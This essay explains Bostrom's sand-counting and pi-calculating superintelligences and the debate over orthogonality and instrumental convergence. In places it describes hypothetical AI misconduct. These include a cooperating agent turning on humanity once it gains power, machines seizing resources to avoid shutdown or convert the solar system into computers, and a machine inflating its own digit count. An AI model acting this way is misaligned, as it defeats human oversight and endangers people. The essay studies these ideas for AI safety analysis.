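# Bostrom's sand-counting and pi-calculating superintelligences

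## The two goals in Bostrom's texts

The sand-counting and pi-calculating superintelligences are two imaginary machines described by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Each machine has abilities on that scale and only one goal. In his paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom says it is easy to imagine an AI "whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay". In the same sentence, he also mentions an AI that calculates decimal places of pi "indefinitely" and one that fills as much of the universe as it can reach with paperclips.

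Boracay, a small Philippine island famous for its white beaches, has an enormous but finite number of grains of sand. Pi is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, and its decimals (3.14159...) never end or settle into a repeating pattern. Bostrom used the goals of counting Boracay's sand and calculating pi's decimals, in the paper and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to illustrate two claims about how an agent's intelligence relates to its goals.

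### The terms and the two theses

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which many people do to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they do care about. For the sand-counter, counting the sand is the final goal, and getting a boat to the island or a better microscope would be an instrumental goal.

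Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whether or not the end is worth pursuing. A machine that predicts the tides and designs excellent instruments for sorting sand is to that extent intelligent, even if the sorting is pointless. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers would not call an agent fully rational if its basic preferences were perverse enough, and he does not need to dispute this. He is interested in what a machine could do to the world, which depends on its skill at planning.

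Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent. He allows some exceptions: a very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated set of motives, and a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked.

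The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these would improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. He credits the underlying idea to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 about "basic drives" in advanced AI systems. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge of the kind people feel, and people can pursue an instrumental goal, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

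### The examples in the 2012 paper

The Boracay sentence also reflects that worry about importing human psychology. It ends an argument against anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that lack them, as when people say that a vending machine is thinking about their hot chocolate or that the car did not want to start. Bostrom thinks the same habit distorts expectations about AI, and he tries to loosen it by asking the reader to picture a space of all possible minds. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the British television comedian, seem about as different as two people can be. But an observer who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose, because the cortex has the same layers, types of neuron and neurotransmitters in both. The two seem far apart only because we judge difference by comparing humans with one another.

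He then borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Covers of old pulp science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman herself and did not consider whether a giant insect would find her attractive.

Bostrom then argues that even the alien monster would be more familiar than an AI. An alien that evolved would probably care about food, temperature, injury, predators or offspring, and one from a social species might care about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things. It could instead aim to count grains of sand, calculate pi or make paperclips. These examples come at the far end of a series that starts with two humans and moves on to an alien. The argument removes a reason to expect humanlike motives in a machine, but it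 does not yet give a reason to expect sand-counting in particular. Bostrom also allows that at least one kind of AI, a detailed digital copy of a human brain, might well have human motives.

Three pages later he returns to the examples, writing that artificial minds can have goals "as bizarre by our lights as sand-grain-counting or paperclip-maximizing". "By our lights" means that the goals are bizarre by human standards, which leaves open whether the machine has made any mistake. He argues that an agent with a bizarre goal may still be predictable, based on what its designers intended, any motives it inherited from a human template, and what it would need to pursue almost any goal.

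The paper's conclusion focuses on pi. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would share traits people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity, benevolence, humility and a taste for refined culture. He writes that a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi is just as possible as one with those traits, and probably easier to build. In the next paragraph he warns that such agents might not leave human interests alone, and mentions sand and paperclips only in a parenthesis. In the last scenario, which uses only the pi example, an agent that has been cooperating turns on humanity once it expects to get more decimals by doing so.

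### The book and the paper on value porosity

The sand and pi examples return, with small changes, on page 107 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter that has the same title as the 2012 paper and also reuses Arendt, Hill and the bug-eyed monster. Bostrom wrote in the paper that one can easily conceive of such an AI, but in the book he writes that there is "nothing paradoxical" about one. This is a slightly different claim, about consistency instead of imagination, and it is safer because people often fail to imagine things that contain no contradiction. He also added a comparison between programming a machine to track digits of pi and programming it to track human flourishing, to support the claim that simple goals are easier to build.

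Bostrom returns to pi on page 116, at the start of the chapter on whether doom is the default outcome, and repeats the list of wise traits almost word for word. In 2012 he wrote that the pi machine was "probably" easier to build, but here he calls it "technically a lot easier". He also replaces the closing scenario, in which the machine turns on humanity to get more decimals, with a longer and more general discussion of AIs that cooperate while they are weak.

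Many readers will have first met the examples in the magazine Slate, which ran an adaptation of the page 107 passage. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, gives the adaptation's headline as "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines". The extract on the blog Afflictor keeps sand, pi and paperclips together and contains nothing frightening. In it, Bostrom compares the motives of AIs with those of aliens and says which goals are easier to program.

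Bostrom used pi again, without the sand, in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (December 2014). The paper is about what to do if nobody works out in time how to give a superintelligence good values. It explores simpler fallback goals, including "porous" ones, which other AIs elsewhere in the universe could help to satisfy using few resources, in exchange for influence over ours. Bostrom writes that the goal of calculating "as many digits in the decimal expansion of π as possible" may be fairly easy to program but is unlikely to give a safe machine. He contrasts this with humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, which might turn out well but which nobody knows how to code. Later in the same introduction, he uses paperclips as his example of a random, worthless goal and calls them "the standard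 example".

The wording of the pi goal has changed over time. A machine with the goal of calculating decimals "indefinitely" could meet it by producing one digit a year for ever. If the goal is instead to calculate as many digits as possible, the machine has a reason to work faster and get more hardware. This second goal is plainly unbounded, meaning that more of it can always be achieved.

The sand-counting goal also changes. Counting the grains on Boracay is a bounded goal, because a single correct total completes it. The 2012 conclusion and page 116 of the book mention only "counting grains of sand", without naming the island or indicating where the counting stops. Bostrom does not remark on either change. Both passages concern the pursuit of unlimited resources, which is harder to explain if the goal is bounded, and their wording does not require the reader to assume that the sand-counter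 is still the one from Boracay.

### Why goals like these

Bostrom himself gives some of the reasons for choosing such goals. The goals show how far an artificial mind could lie from human motives, and he thinks they would be easier to install than human values. In the book he calls them "meaningless" and "reductionistic". Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reports that he devised the paperclip example to expose flaws in how people think about superintelligence. He told her that people picture such machines as particularly clever maths nerds.

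Bostrom does not spell out his other reasons, but they are easy to infer. Neither goal contains any malice. If the machine wanted to conquer the world, readers could blame the danger on its wickedness, and if it wanted to cure cancer, they might credit it with good sense. Counting sand leaves them nothing to admire except the intelligence. This removes the usual temptation to infer goals from intelligence or the reverse, which helps an argument that the two can vary independently. The example also provokes the objection the argument is meant to answer, that anything so clever would surely notice how silly its project was. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) uses pi, alongside paperclips, to make the point that high intelligence does not imply that a machine would find such a goal dumb and take up art or human happiness instead. A more recent example appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Why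 are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book. Its machine wants only tiny cubes, and it understands the world perfectly well but still steers towards more of them.

Pi fits this purpose less well than sand does, because many people find pi fascinating, and some have spent years computing its digits or proving things about it. A machine devoted to pi looks rather like the maths nerd Bostrom complained about, and a reader could much more easily see a recognisable, even respectable, passion in it than in a machine that counts grains of sand.

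Bostrom gives no reason for choosing Boracay, either in the 2012 paper or where the name appears in the book. Any beach would have served the argument, but naming an island does set a boundary, which makes "the sand on Boracay" a definite, if very large, collection.

### Earlier machines

The idea of a machine that wrecks the world to carry out a calculation predates the 2012 paper. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. The entry attributes the idea only "possibly" to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. It also refers to a longer discussion in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001).

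Bostrom's own version followed in 2002, in a paper on threats to human survival. In it, people tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The paperclip maximiser came a year later, in an essay on the ethics of advanced AI, as a machine that converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The 2002 example is about an instruction that goes wrong, whereas in the 2012 example nobody instructs the pi-calculating machine. Bostrom assumes it has its goal and asks what would follow.

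Calculating pi is a better example than making paperclips in one respect, because it doesn't involve manufacturing anything. A paperclip maximiser needs metal because paperclips are made of it, so one could attribute its demand for matter to its unusual goal of making objects. A machine calculating pi would need matter only as a means, for processors, memory and power. In *Computronium*, another wiki entry on the same site, Fox uses the Riemann hypothesis to argue that a purely mathematical goal shows most directly why an agent might convert everything in reach into computers, because the goal involves only computation.

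Unlike making paperclips or calculating pi, counting the grains of sand on Boracay has an end. More steel always allows more paperclips, and more computers allow more digits, but once a machine has the correct count, there is no larger quantity of anything for it to pursue. Of the three goals, this one therefore gives the least support to the expectation that a superintelligence will seek resources without limit.

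## Whether a superintelligence could have such a goal

Bostrom's case that a sand-counting superintelligence is possible takes up only a few lines of his paper. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Intelligence is skill at finding means to an end.
2. A search for means can serve any end.
3. So an agent could be superintelligent and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

The machine would have to understand tides, erosion and optics to count the sand, but it could understand them whatever its reason for wanting the total. Bostrom allows exceptions for goals too complex for an agent's memory and for agents that want to be stupid. Neither applies here, because counting sand is a simple goal and does not concern the counter's own intelligence. He adds that an agent may not have a motive unless the motive is connected to the way it makes decisions. A file containing the words "count the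 sand" would not be a goal if nothing in the machine acted on it.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel complains that possibility in principle is beside the point, but some critics deny that a superintelligence could have such a goal at all, so the possibility needs a defence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that making a system very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. This is not enough, because one could accept it and still think that every superintelligence must choose from a dozen or so sensible goals that don't include counting sand.

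The large number of possible minds is also weak support for the claim that a superintelligence could have such a goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, concedes that the same reasoning would support minds that think 2 + 2 = 5. A sceptical commenter there compares it to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers, when in fact none does. A better defence would describe how an agent with such a goal could work.

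### Paid agents and constructed agents

In a thought experiment on Arbital, aliens credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make. People would have little difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would keep growing food because they would need to eat to continue making paperclips. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a question of fact, and the answer is the same whether the planner wants paperclips for the money or for their own sake. So an agent that simply wanted paperclips could plan just as well. The same argument applies to pi. A company paid for each digit would look for faster algorithms and cheaper electricity, and a machine that valued the digits themselves could follow the same plans.

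Arbital also concludes that such an agent need not be twisted or have any blind spot. This would be false if a machine could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and if that failure made it less intelligent. The payment argument does not rule this out, because people who make paperclips for a fortune have a good reason to make them, and an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake lacks that reason. The argument does show that any obstacle must lie in the motive, since the planning is the same in both cases.

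In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, who was Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, tries to show that a superintelligence with such a goal could exist. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. He starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can maximise any reward signal but that no real computer could run. Suppose an agent with resources on that scale wanted the sand counted and set out to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would count it. If it succeeded, the machine would be possible even though its designer is not. Anyone who thinks the machine is impossible must therefore say that the designer would fail, that a highly motivated human society would fail even with a million years and enormous resources, and that no training or evolution could ever produce the machine.

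These are strong claims, but as Armstrong says, they all follow from the first one, that no efficient real-world sand-counter can exist. Someone who already believes that intelligence brings good values with it will expect every attempt to build one to fail for that reason. The list shows how much their position commits them to, but it doesn't refute it.

His argument from oracles is harder to resist. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions, including questions about what would happen if someone took a certain action. If an oracle were connected to a machine of ordinary human ability whose goal is to count the sand, the machine could ask the oracle what each plan would lead to and pick the best. Together the two would behave like a superintelligent sand-counter. Anyone who denies that this is possible has to say either that nobody could build an oracle or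 that it would stop giving accurate answers when someone used them for a silly purpose. What the combined system could do to the world depends only on the behaviour of the whole, even if one objects that the intelligence and the goal belong to different parts.

Armstrong also points out that a person with a gun to their head will put all their ability into almost any task. A designer could build a similar threat into a machine by adding a simple component that erases the intelligent part if it stops producing new digits of pi. This is a less convincing example of a final goal, because the intelligent part calculates pi only to survive. Armstrong thinks that if this part were anything like a human, it would soon want the digits for their own sake.

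*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* objects that Armstrong argues only against an extreme view, that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. This is a little unfair, because he also considers the milder view that large categories of goals are impossible for a superintelligence. But he admits that his argument has less force against the milder view, and a critic of the sand-counter needs only that view.

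Even if a superintelligence could not have certain goals, it might still be able to have the goal of counting sand or calculating pi. In the comments on the Arbital entry, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that 99% confidence in orthogonality is far too high. He suggests, for instance, that powerful systems may be able to efficiently pursue only goals that concern their own sensory input or reward. In that case, calculating pi would probably be a more feasible goal than counting sand, because a computer can check the digits of pi internally, whereas the number of grains on a beach is a fact about the outside world. But Christiano thinks that if some goals are ruled out, human values are much more likely than paperclips to be among them.

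### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that intelligence, in the sense of skill at finding means, can go with any goal. But they object that people who warn about superintelligence switch to a different sense when they explain why it would be so powerful. In this second sense, intelligence is general, like human intelligence but greater, and a being that has it can think about its goals as well as its means. They point out that a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this and stop.

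Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. According to the usual story, this machine could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it could never think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find this limit arbitrary. If the machine can think about its power supply, they see no reason why it should not also think about whether to play.

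Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can consider any of these thoughts, but that intelligence also means not accepting false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. He says that to an agent that cares only about Go, "better" means winning more games, so it is false that keeping a promise is better if it doesn't change the number of wins. This is not a very good answer, since a superintelligence would know that people mean something else by "better". His simpler answer is that the machine could agree that killing everybody would break the Ten Commandments, or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, and not care. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, similarly allows that a superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone alive and have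 no motive to act on them.

Ethics is presumably among the domains in which a superintelligence, by Bostrom's definition, far exceeds people, so the sand-counter has to be very good at ethics. Müller and Cannon would need to show that anyone who is good at judging goals will also adopt the goals they judge best, and their evidence is that humans sometimes do.

A similar complaint is that a mind superior to ours in every respect would have too much common sense to devote itself to counting sand. But a machine could know exactly what people consider sensible and still choose its actions by their effect on the count. Likewise, people know that natural selection gave them a sex drive because sex led to offspring, and they use contraception anyway. Common sense would be more relevant if the machine were following an instruction, because it would help the machine work out what the speaker meant,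 but the sand-counter has not misunderstood anyone.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions the separation of intelligence from values in a different way. It calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is full of values, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This suggests that a learner needs some values to guide its attention, but the goal of counting sand could guide it too, for example by giving the machine a reason to study tides. Arbital argues more generally that a machine can do science well without curiosity if it sees that the results will be useful later.

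Dung discusses a related suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that sensitivity to evidence and to ethical considerations may develop together, making it hard to remove one without damaging the other. Railton does not say that this is the only way to build a superintelligence. Dung argues that to refute the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that an agent cannot have or learn certain problem-solving abilities without certain final goals. He leaves open whether a machine could learn everything a superintelligence can do no matter which goal it pursued.

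*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) avoids the dispute over the word "intelligence" by using it for pursuing a goal and using "wisdom" for asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. The sand-counter is then intelligent but not wise. This distinction describes the machine clearly, but it is not independent evidence that the machine is possible, because the paper relies on Bostrom's thesis to show that intelligence can exist without wisdom.

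### Whether it would learn that counting sand is pointless

The philosopher John Danaher describes what he calls the motivating belief objection in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). The objection assumes that some true beliefs necessarily motivate anyone who has them, and that more intelligent agents have more true beliefs. If so, there are goals that a superintelligence must have and others that it cannot have. The objection is strongest when combined with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone wants or thinks. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover that counting sand is not worth doing, and the discovery would make it stop.

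A moral realist can also compare morality with mathematics. A machine capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, and if it can reason its way to mathematical truths, it should be able to reach moral ones too. Being able to imagine a brilliant sand-counter doesn't prove much against this. We can also imagine a genius who is right about everything except evolution, but we would expect someone that good at reasoning to correct the mistake. This is a fair warning against relying on imagination, but the comparison with mathematics only concerns what the machine would believe. Knowing calculus does not make anyone want to do anything in particular, so the objection still depends on moral beliefs motivating in a way that mathematical beliefs do not.

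According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, beliefs cannot move an agent to act without some desire. If this is true, the objection fails. But philosophers dispute the theory, and Bostrom offers three replies that do not depend on it.

One reply is that the agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. Danaher expects a committed moral realist to answer that moral beliefs would be the stronger motive. But then moral beliefs would have to outweigh every competing desire in every possible mind, which is much stronger than the objection's original assumption. Plenty of people sincerely think they should give more to charity and feel some pull to do so, but still don't. The standing-desire reply seems better than Danaher allows.

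Bostrom also suggests that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent need not acquire the motivating beliefs. Danaher finds this harder to refute, because an agent can be good at getting what it wants without believing the truth about everything. Bostrom's suggestion is plausible for a machine that is good only at planning, since the number of grains doesn't depend on ethics, but less plausible for a superintelligence. If there are moral facts and humans can learn them, a machine that outperforms humans in nearly every domain could presumably learn them too.

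Finally, Bostrom suggests that a very alien system might have nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Danaher finds this hard to imagine. Arbital describes something close to it, a machine that works entirely by answering factual questions. It calculates how many paperclips each action would lead to and performs the action with the highest number. It never evaluates whether paperclips are worth having, so a moral truth could not change the result at any step.

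According to Häggström, morality would stop such a machine only if an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and any agent that knows it is compelled to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them, and 45% favoured the opposite view.

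Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism would not rule out such a goal. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory perfectly well but feel no inclination to behave morally. Strong internalists do not deny that such people could exist, but they say that an amoralist who calls something wrong is not making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because the amoralist is only repeating how others use the word. They would have to say the same about a machine that declared counting sand a waste of time and carried on counting, so their view gives us no reason to expect the machine to stop.

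### Whether it would change its mind

The usual argument that a superintelligence could keep such a goal is that an agent has a reason to keep whatever final goal it has. This answers the objection that people give up projects that come to seem pointless, and that a superintelligence might do so sooner than we would. Suppose the sand-counter considers becoming a lover of poetry instead. It would judge the change by its only standard, which is whether the sand gets counted. A lover of poetry would probably leave the count unfinished, so the machine decides against it. Arbital compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he does not now want anyone to be murdered. The argument applies only to final goals, so the machine would still exchange its boat, which is just a means to its goal, for a better one.

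The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström replied that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never been just to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier to do. He admits that this is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind.

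In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the argument that an agent has reason to keep its goals. They argue that dropping a goal does not mean failing to pursue a goal one has, because the agent may do everything the goal requires until it drops it, and afterwards it no longer has that goal. One can answer that the sand-counter makes the decision while it still wants the sand counted and can foresee that the change would leave the job undone. But even if they are right, the machine remains possible, because their argument would show only that an agent can give up its goal without being a bad planner, not that it must.

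Bostrom himself lists situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal:

- It wants others to trust it, and they can see what its goals are.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- One of its goals is to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.
- Part of its goal takes up a lot of storage and will probably never make a difference.

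Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the point about trust in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They describe a paperclip maximiser that expects its programmers to turn it off. It would like to promise to look after them, but they would have no reason to believe it, because it would gain by breaking the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites itself to care about their wishes as much as about paperclips, because it expects this to lead to more paperclips.

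Miller and colleagues treat this as a counterexample to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in any given environment. It does not affect the weak form, which requires only that they can go together in some environment. A machine much more powerful than everyone around it would not need to win their trust, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis holds in that case. The machine in their story gives up part of its goal to get more paperclips, not because it concludes that paperclips are pointless.

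### Human cases

Philosophers were discussing people with strange goals long before anyone asked whether a superintelligence could have them. Their examples help to separate three criticisms that are easy to confuse. A goal may be irrational, because there are good reasons against it, or unintelligible, because nobody can see what is attractive about it. The third criticism is that the agent is unintelligent, which in Bostrom's sense is true only if it is bad at predicting and planning.

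In his 1971 book A Theory of Justice, John Rawls imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and who makes a living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls expects us to look for another explanation first, for example that the man is neurotic and counts grass to avoid people. But if the man enjoys nothing else and cannot be changed, Rawls accepts that a rational plan for his life will centre on counting grass. The man closely resembles Bostrom's sand-counter, although Bostrom does not say that his machine enjoys anything. This makes the machine's goal harder to understand, but it does not make the machine worse at counting.

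Derek Parfit, in his 1984 book Reasons and Persons, describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except those on future Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony on a future Tuesday than slight pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and says only that the man need not be unintelligent. The man already knows that Tuesday is an arbitrary label, and he has no false beliefs about time or about who will be in pain, so it is hard to see what he would learn by being more intelligent that would make him start to care.

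In her 1957 book Intention, Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any further purpose. She thinks we would try to find out what he sees in the mud, and that if he could tell us nothing, we would not understand what he meant by wanting it. On this view, it may be a mistake to say that a machine "wants" to count sand if it finds nothing good about counting. Armstrong uses a less demanding test, on which an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine that produced a count of Boracay's sand wherever it started, and whatever stood in its way, would pass. Even if Anscombe's readers prefer not to call that wanting, the machine would be just as good at getting the sand counted.

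## Whether simple goals are easier to build, and whether real systems acquire them

Bostrom thinks that an AI whose only goal is to count sand or calculate pi would be easier to create than one with human-like values. In the 2012 paper, he says this about both examples without giving a reason. In the 2014 book, he argues that a programmer could easily write a program that measures how many digits of pi a machine has calculated and stored, but that one that reliably measured human flourishing or global justice would be very hard to write. He adds that a simple goal would also be easier for an AI to learn. A programmer who mainly wants to get an AI working and see it behave impressively might therefore choose such a goal.

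This reason is about measuring a goal, which is only part of building a machine that has it. Someone would still have to connect the digit count to the way the machine makes decisions, and the connection would have to survive any changes the machine made to itself. Bostrom's footnote about the difficulty of giving a superintelligence a chosen goal applies to pi as well. His comparison can still be right, because the builders of a machine devoted to human flourishing would face the same difficulties and would also have to measure flourishing, but the pi machine may still be very hard to build.

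### Defining digits and grains

Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. Bostrom explains in the book that any definition of it would ultimately have to be written in terms a computer can handle directly, such as mathematical operations and locations in memory. The digits of pi already have such a definition, and a few lines of code can produce them.

Bostrom's paper on value porosity, which makes the same contrast between pi and human values, also helps to explain why sand is harder than pi. In it, he considers telling an AI to copy whatever physical structures alien AIs build. Programmers would then have to express space, time and matter in code, and define what counts as a good copy. We see a large person as more like a small person than like a cylinder of the same size and mass, but a crude physical measure might rate the cylinder as closer. Bostrom suggests that a program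 might recognise a data structure without assuming anything about what the world is made of. That could work for a file of digits, but not for a beach, which isn't a data structure.

Geologists usually call a grain "sand" if it is between about 0.06 and 2 millimetres across, and a programmer could borrow that definition but would also have to decide how far Boracay extends under the sea and whether to count the sand in concrete walls or the grains that the tide carries in and out. Much of the island's white sand is broken coral and shell, and a fragment that snaps during the count adds one to the total. The goal also needs a date, because otherwise the machine could remove most of the sand first to make its job easier.

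Even with all this settled, the machine could learn about the beach only through its instruments, but its goal would have to be about the beach, not the readings. A commenter on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) makes the same point about paperclips, noting that no sensor measures the number of paperclips in the universe. In the commenter's example, a badly specified paperclip maximiser might put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and treat its goal as met.

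The pi goal raises fewer questions, but Bostrom's digit-counting program leaves some of them open. If two copies of the first million digits count as two million, the machine should stop calculating and start copying, which takes much less computation. If digits count only while they are in memory, the machine must keep them all, but if erased digits count too, the program has to rely on a record of work it can no longer inspect. The usual way to check a digit is to calculate it again by another method, so the machine can have good reason to believe its digits are correct but may never be certain.

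A programmer could settle the questions about copies and erased digits in a few lines of code. Preventing the machine from tampering with the measurement would be harder. The digit count is a number in memory, and a machine that can rewrite its own software could raise that number without calculating any more digits.

Bostrom's claim therefore holds better for pi than for sand. But sand is still much easier to define than human flourishing, because the programmer can settle doubtful cases arbitrarily. The programmer can exclude grains smaller than 0.06 millimetres and still have a workable counting goal, but arbitrarily excluding part of what makes a life go well may defeat the project's purpose.

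### Whether the machine would have to learn its goal

Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that programmers could not fully write down even the goal of making paperclips. They would have to say whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because the machine had turned all the paper and people into more clips. Showing the machine a paperclip and asking for more things like it would not help, because "like" could refer to the clip's history or to the dust on its surface. He concludes that a superintelligence would have to learn any goal that is even slightly abstract, and that learning a final goal means reasoning about it.

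This runs into a problem Häggström raised. A paperclip maximiser that switches to preserving ecosystems seems to have had a deeper goal all along. But a machine that changes its final goal for no reason has not learned anything. Petersen answers that a machine can make a vague goal more precise by looking for the version that best fits its other goals and its beliefs. For example, it would reject a version that both required and prohibited clips shorter than 20 nanometres.

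Petersen then argues that this search would lead the machine towards ethics. A machine that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between its future self and its descendants, so it would see them all as carrying on one project. It would also see its human designers as earlier participants in that project and consider why they wanted paperclips, which would steer it towards making useful ones. Because the designers' goals are connected with other people's, the machine would try to reconcile everyone's goals, which he thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical.

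The weak point is the step from understanding what the designers meant to caring about what they wanted. An accountant can work out what a tax law means by "dwelling" without sharing the legislators' hopes for housing. Similarly, a sand-counter could find out whether its designers meant to include the seabed without caring why they wanted a count.

Petersen also admits that his argument does not cover goals simple enough to need no learning, such as making paperclips whose alloy, shape and size programmers have specified exactly. If a goal like that could be enough to get a superintelligence going, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". He is inclined to doubt that it could. He tentatively suggests that the means available for achieving a goal may partly determine what the goal is, in which case a superintelligence's many means would make its goal complicated too.

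Pi fits this exception even better than the exactly specified paperclip, because its digits have no alloy or size to specify. If Petersen is right about vague goals, a machine that had to work out what "the sand on Boracay" meant might begin to consider what the count was for, whereas a machine calculating pi would have almost no reason to consider its goal's purpose.

### Goertzel's objection and the replies

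Goertzel objected to the pi example in an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research organisation. Goertzel quotes Bostrom as saying that a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi is probably easier to build, and complains that Bostrom "gives no evidence for this assertion". The complaint was fair in 2012, before Bostrom's book compared the two programs.

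Goertzel also argues that calculating pi is too simple to need superintelligence, which makes it an unlikely goal for a superintelligence. He expects that if someone built one with this goal and connected it to the real world, the goal would be subverted and the machine would end up pursuing "some different, less idiotic goal". He thinks Bostrom treats intelligence as if it existed in a mathematical vacuum, and he proposes replacing the orthogonality thesis with an "Interdependency Thesis", according to which intelligence and final goals are closely and subtly linked in practice, so that a given level of intelligence makes some goals much more probable than others.

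Muehlhauser replies that he does not see why an intelligent system would decide that one of its goals is stupid and replace it, especially since it has a reason to keep its goals. He suggests talking about "optimization power" instead of intelligence, meaning the ability to bring the world into line with one's preferences, whatever they are. A machine with a lot of this power whose final goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis would be very good at solving it. Goertzel answers that calling a superhuman mind an optimiser is like a dog calling a human an "eating and mating power", which is partly true but leaves out most of what humans do.

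Muehlhauser's reply works for a machine that already has a settled goal and can protect it. It does not cover the earlier period, when the builders, the training or the machine's own early changes might replace the goal. Goertzel's prediction could be right about that period, but he does not say what the new goal would be or why it would be less idiotic, and a pi-calculating machine could presumably turn into a sand-counter.

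One reader answers Goertzel that plenty of people devote their lives to pi, and that some build supercomputers to calculate it, which requires several sciences. The reader concludes that pi is "a horrible example" for anyone who thinks a superintelligence would get bored. Another reader correctly objects that Goertzel never mentioned boredom. But the first reader's example does weaken Goertzel's claim that calculating pi doesn't require superintelligence. A line of code can produce the digits eventually, but producing trillions of them quickly takes a lot of mathematics and engineering. The example is weaker evidence that a mind could want only the digits, because the people who love pi also love other things, and many care more about proving theorems than about the digits.

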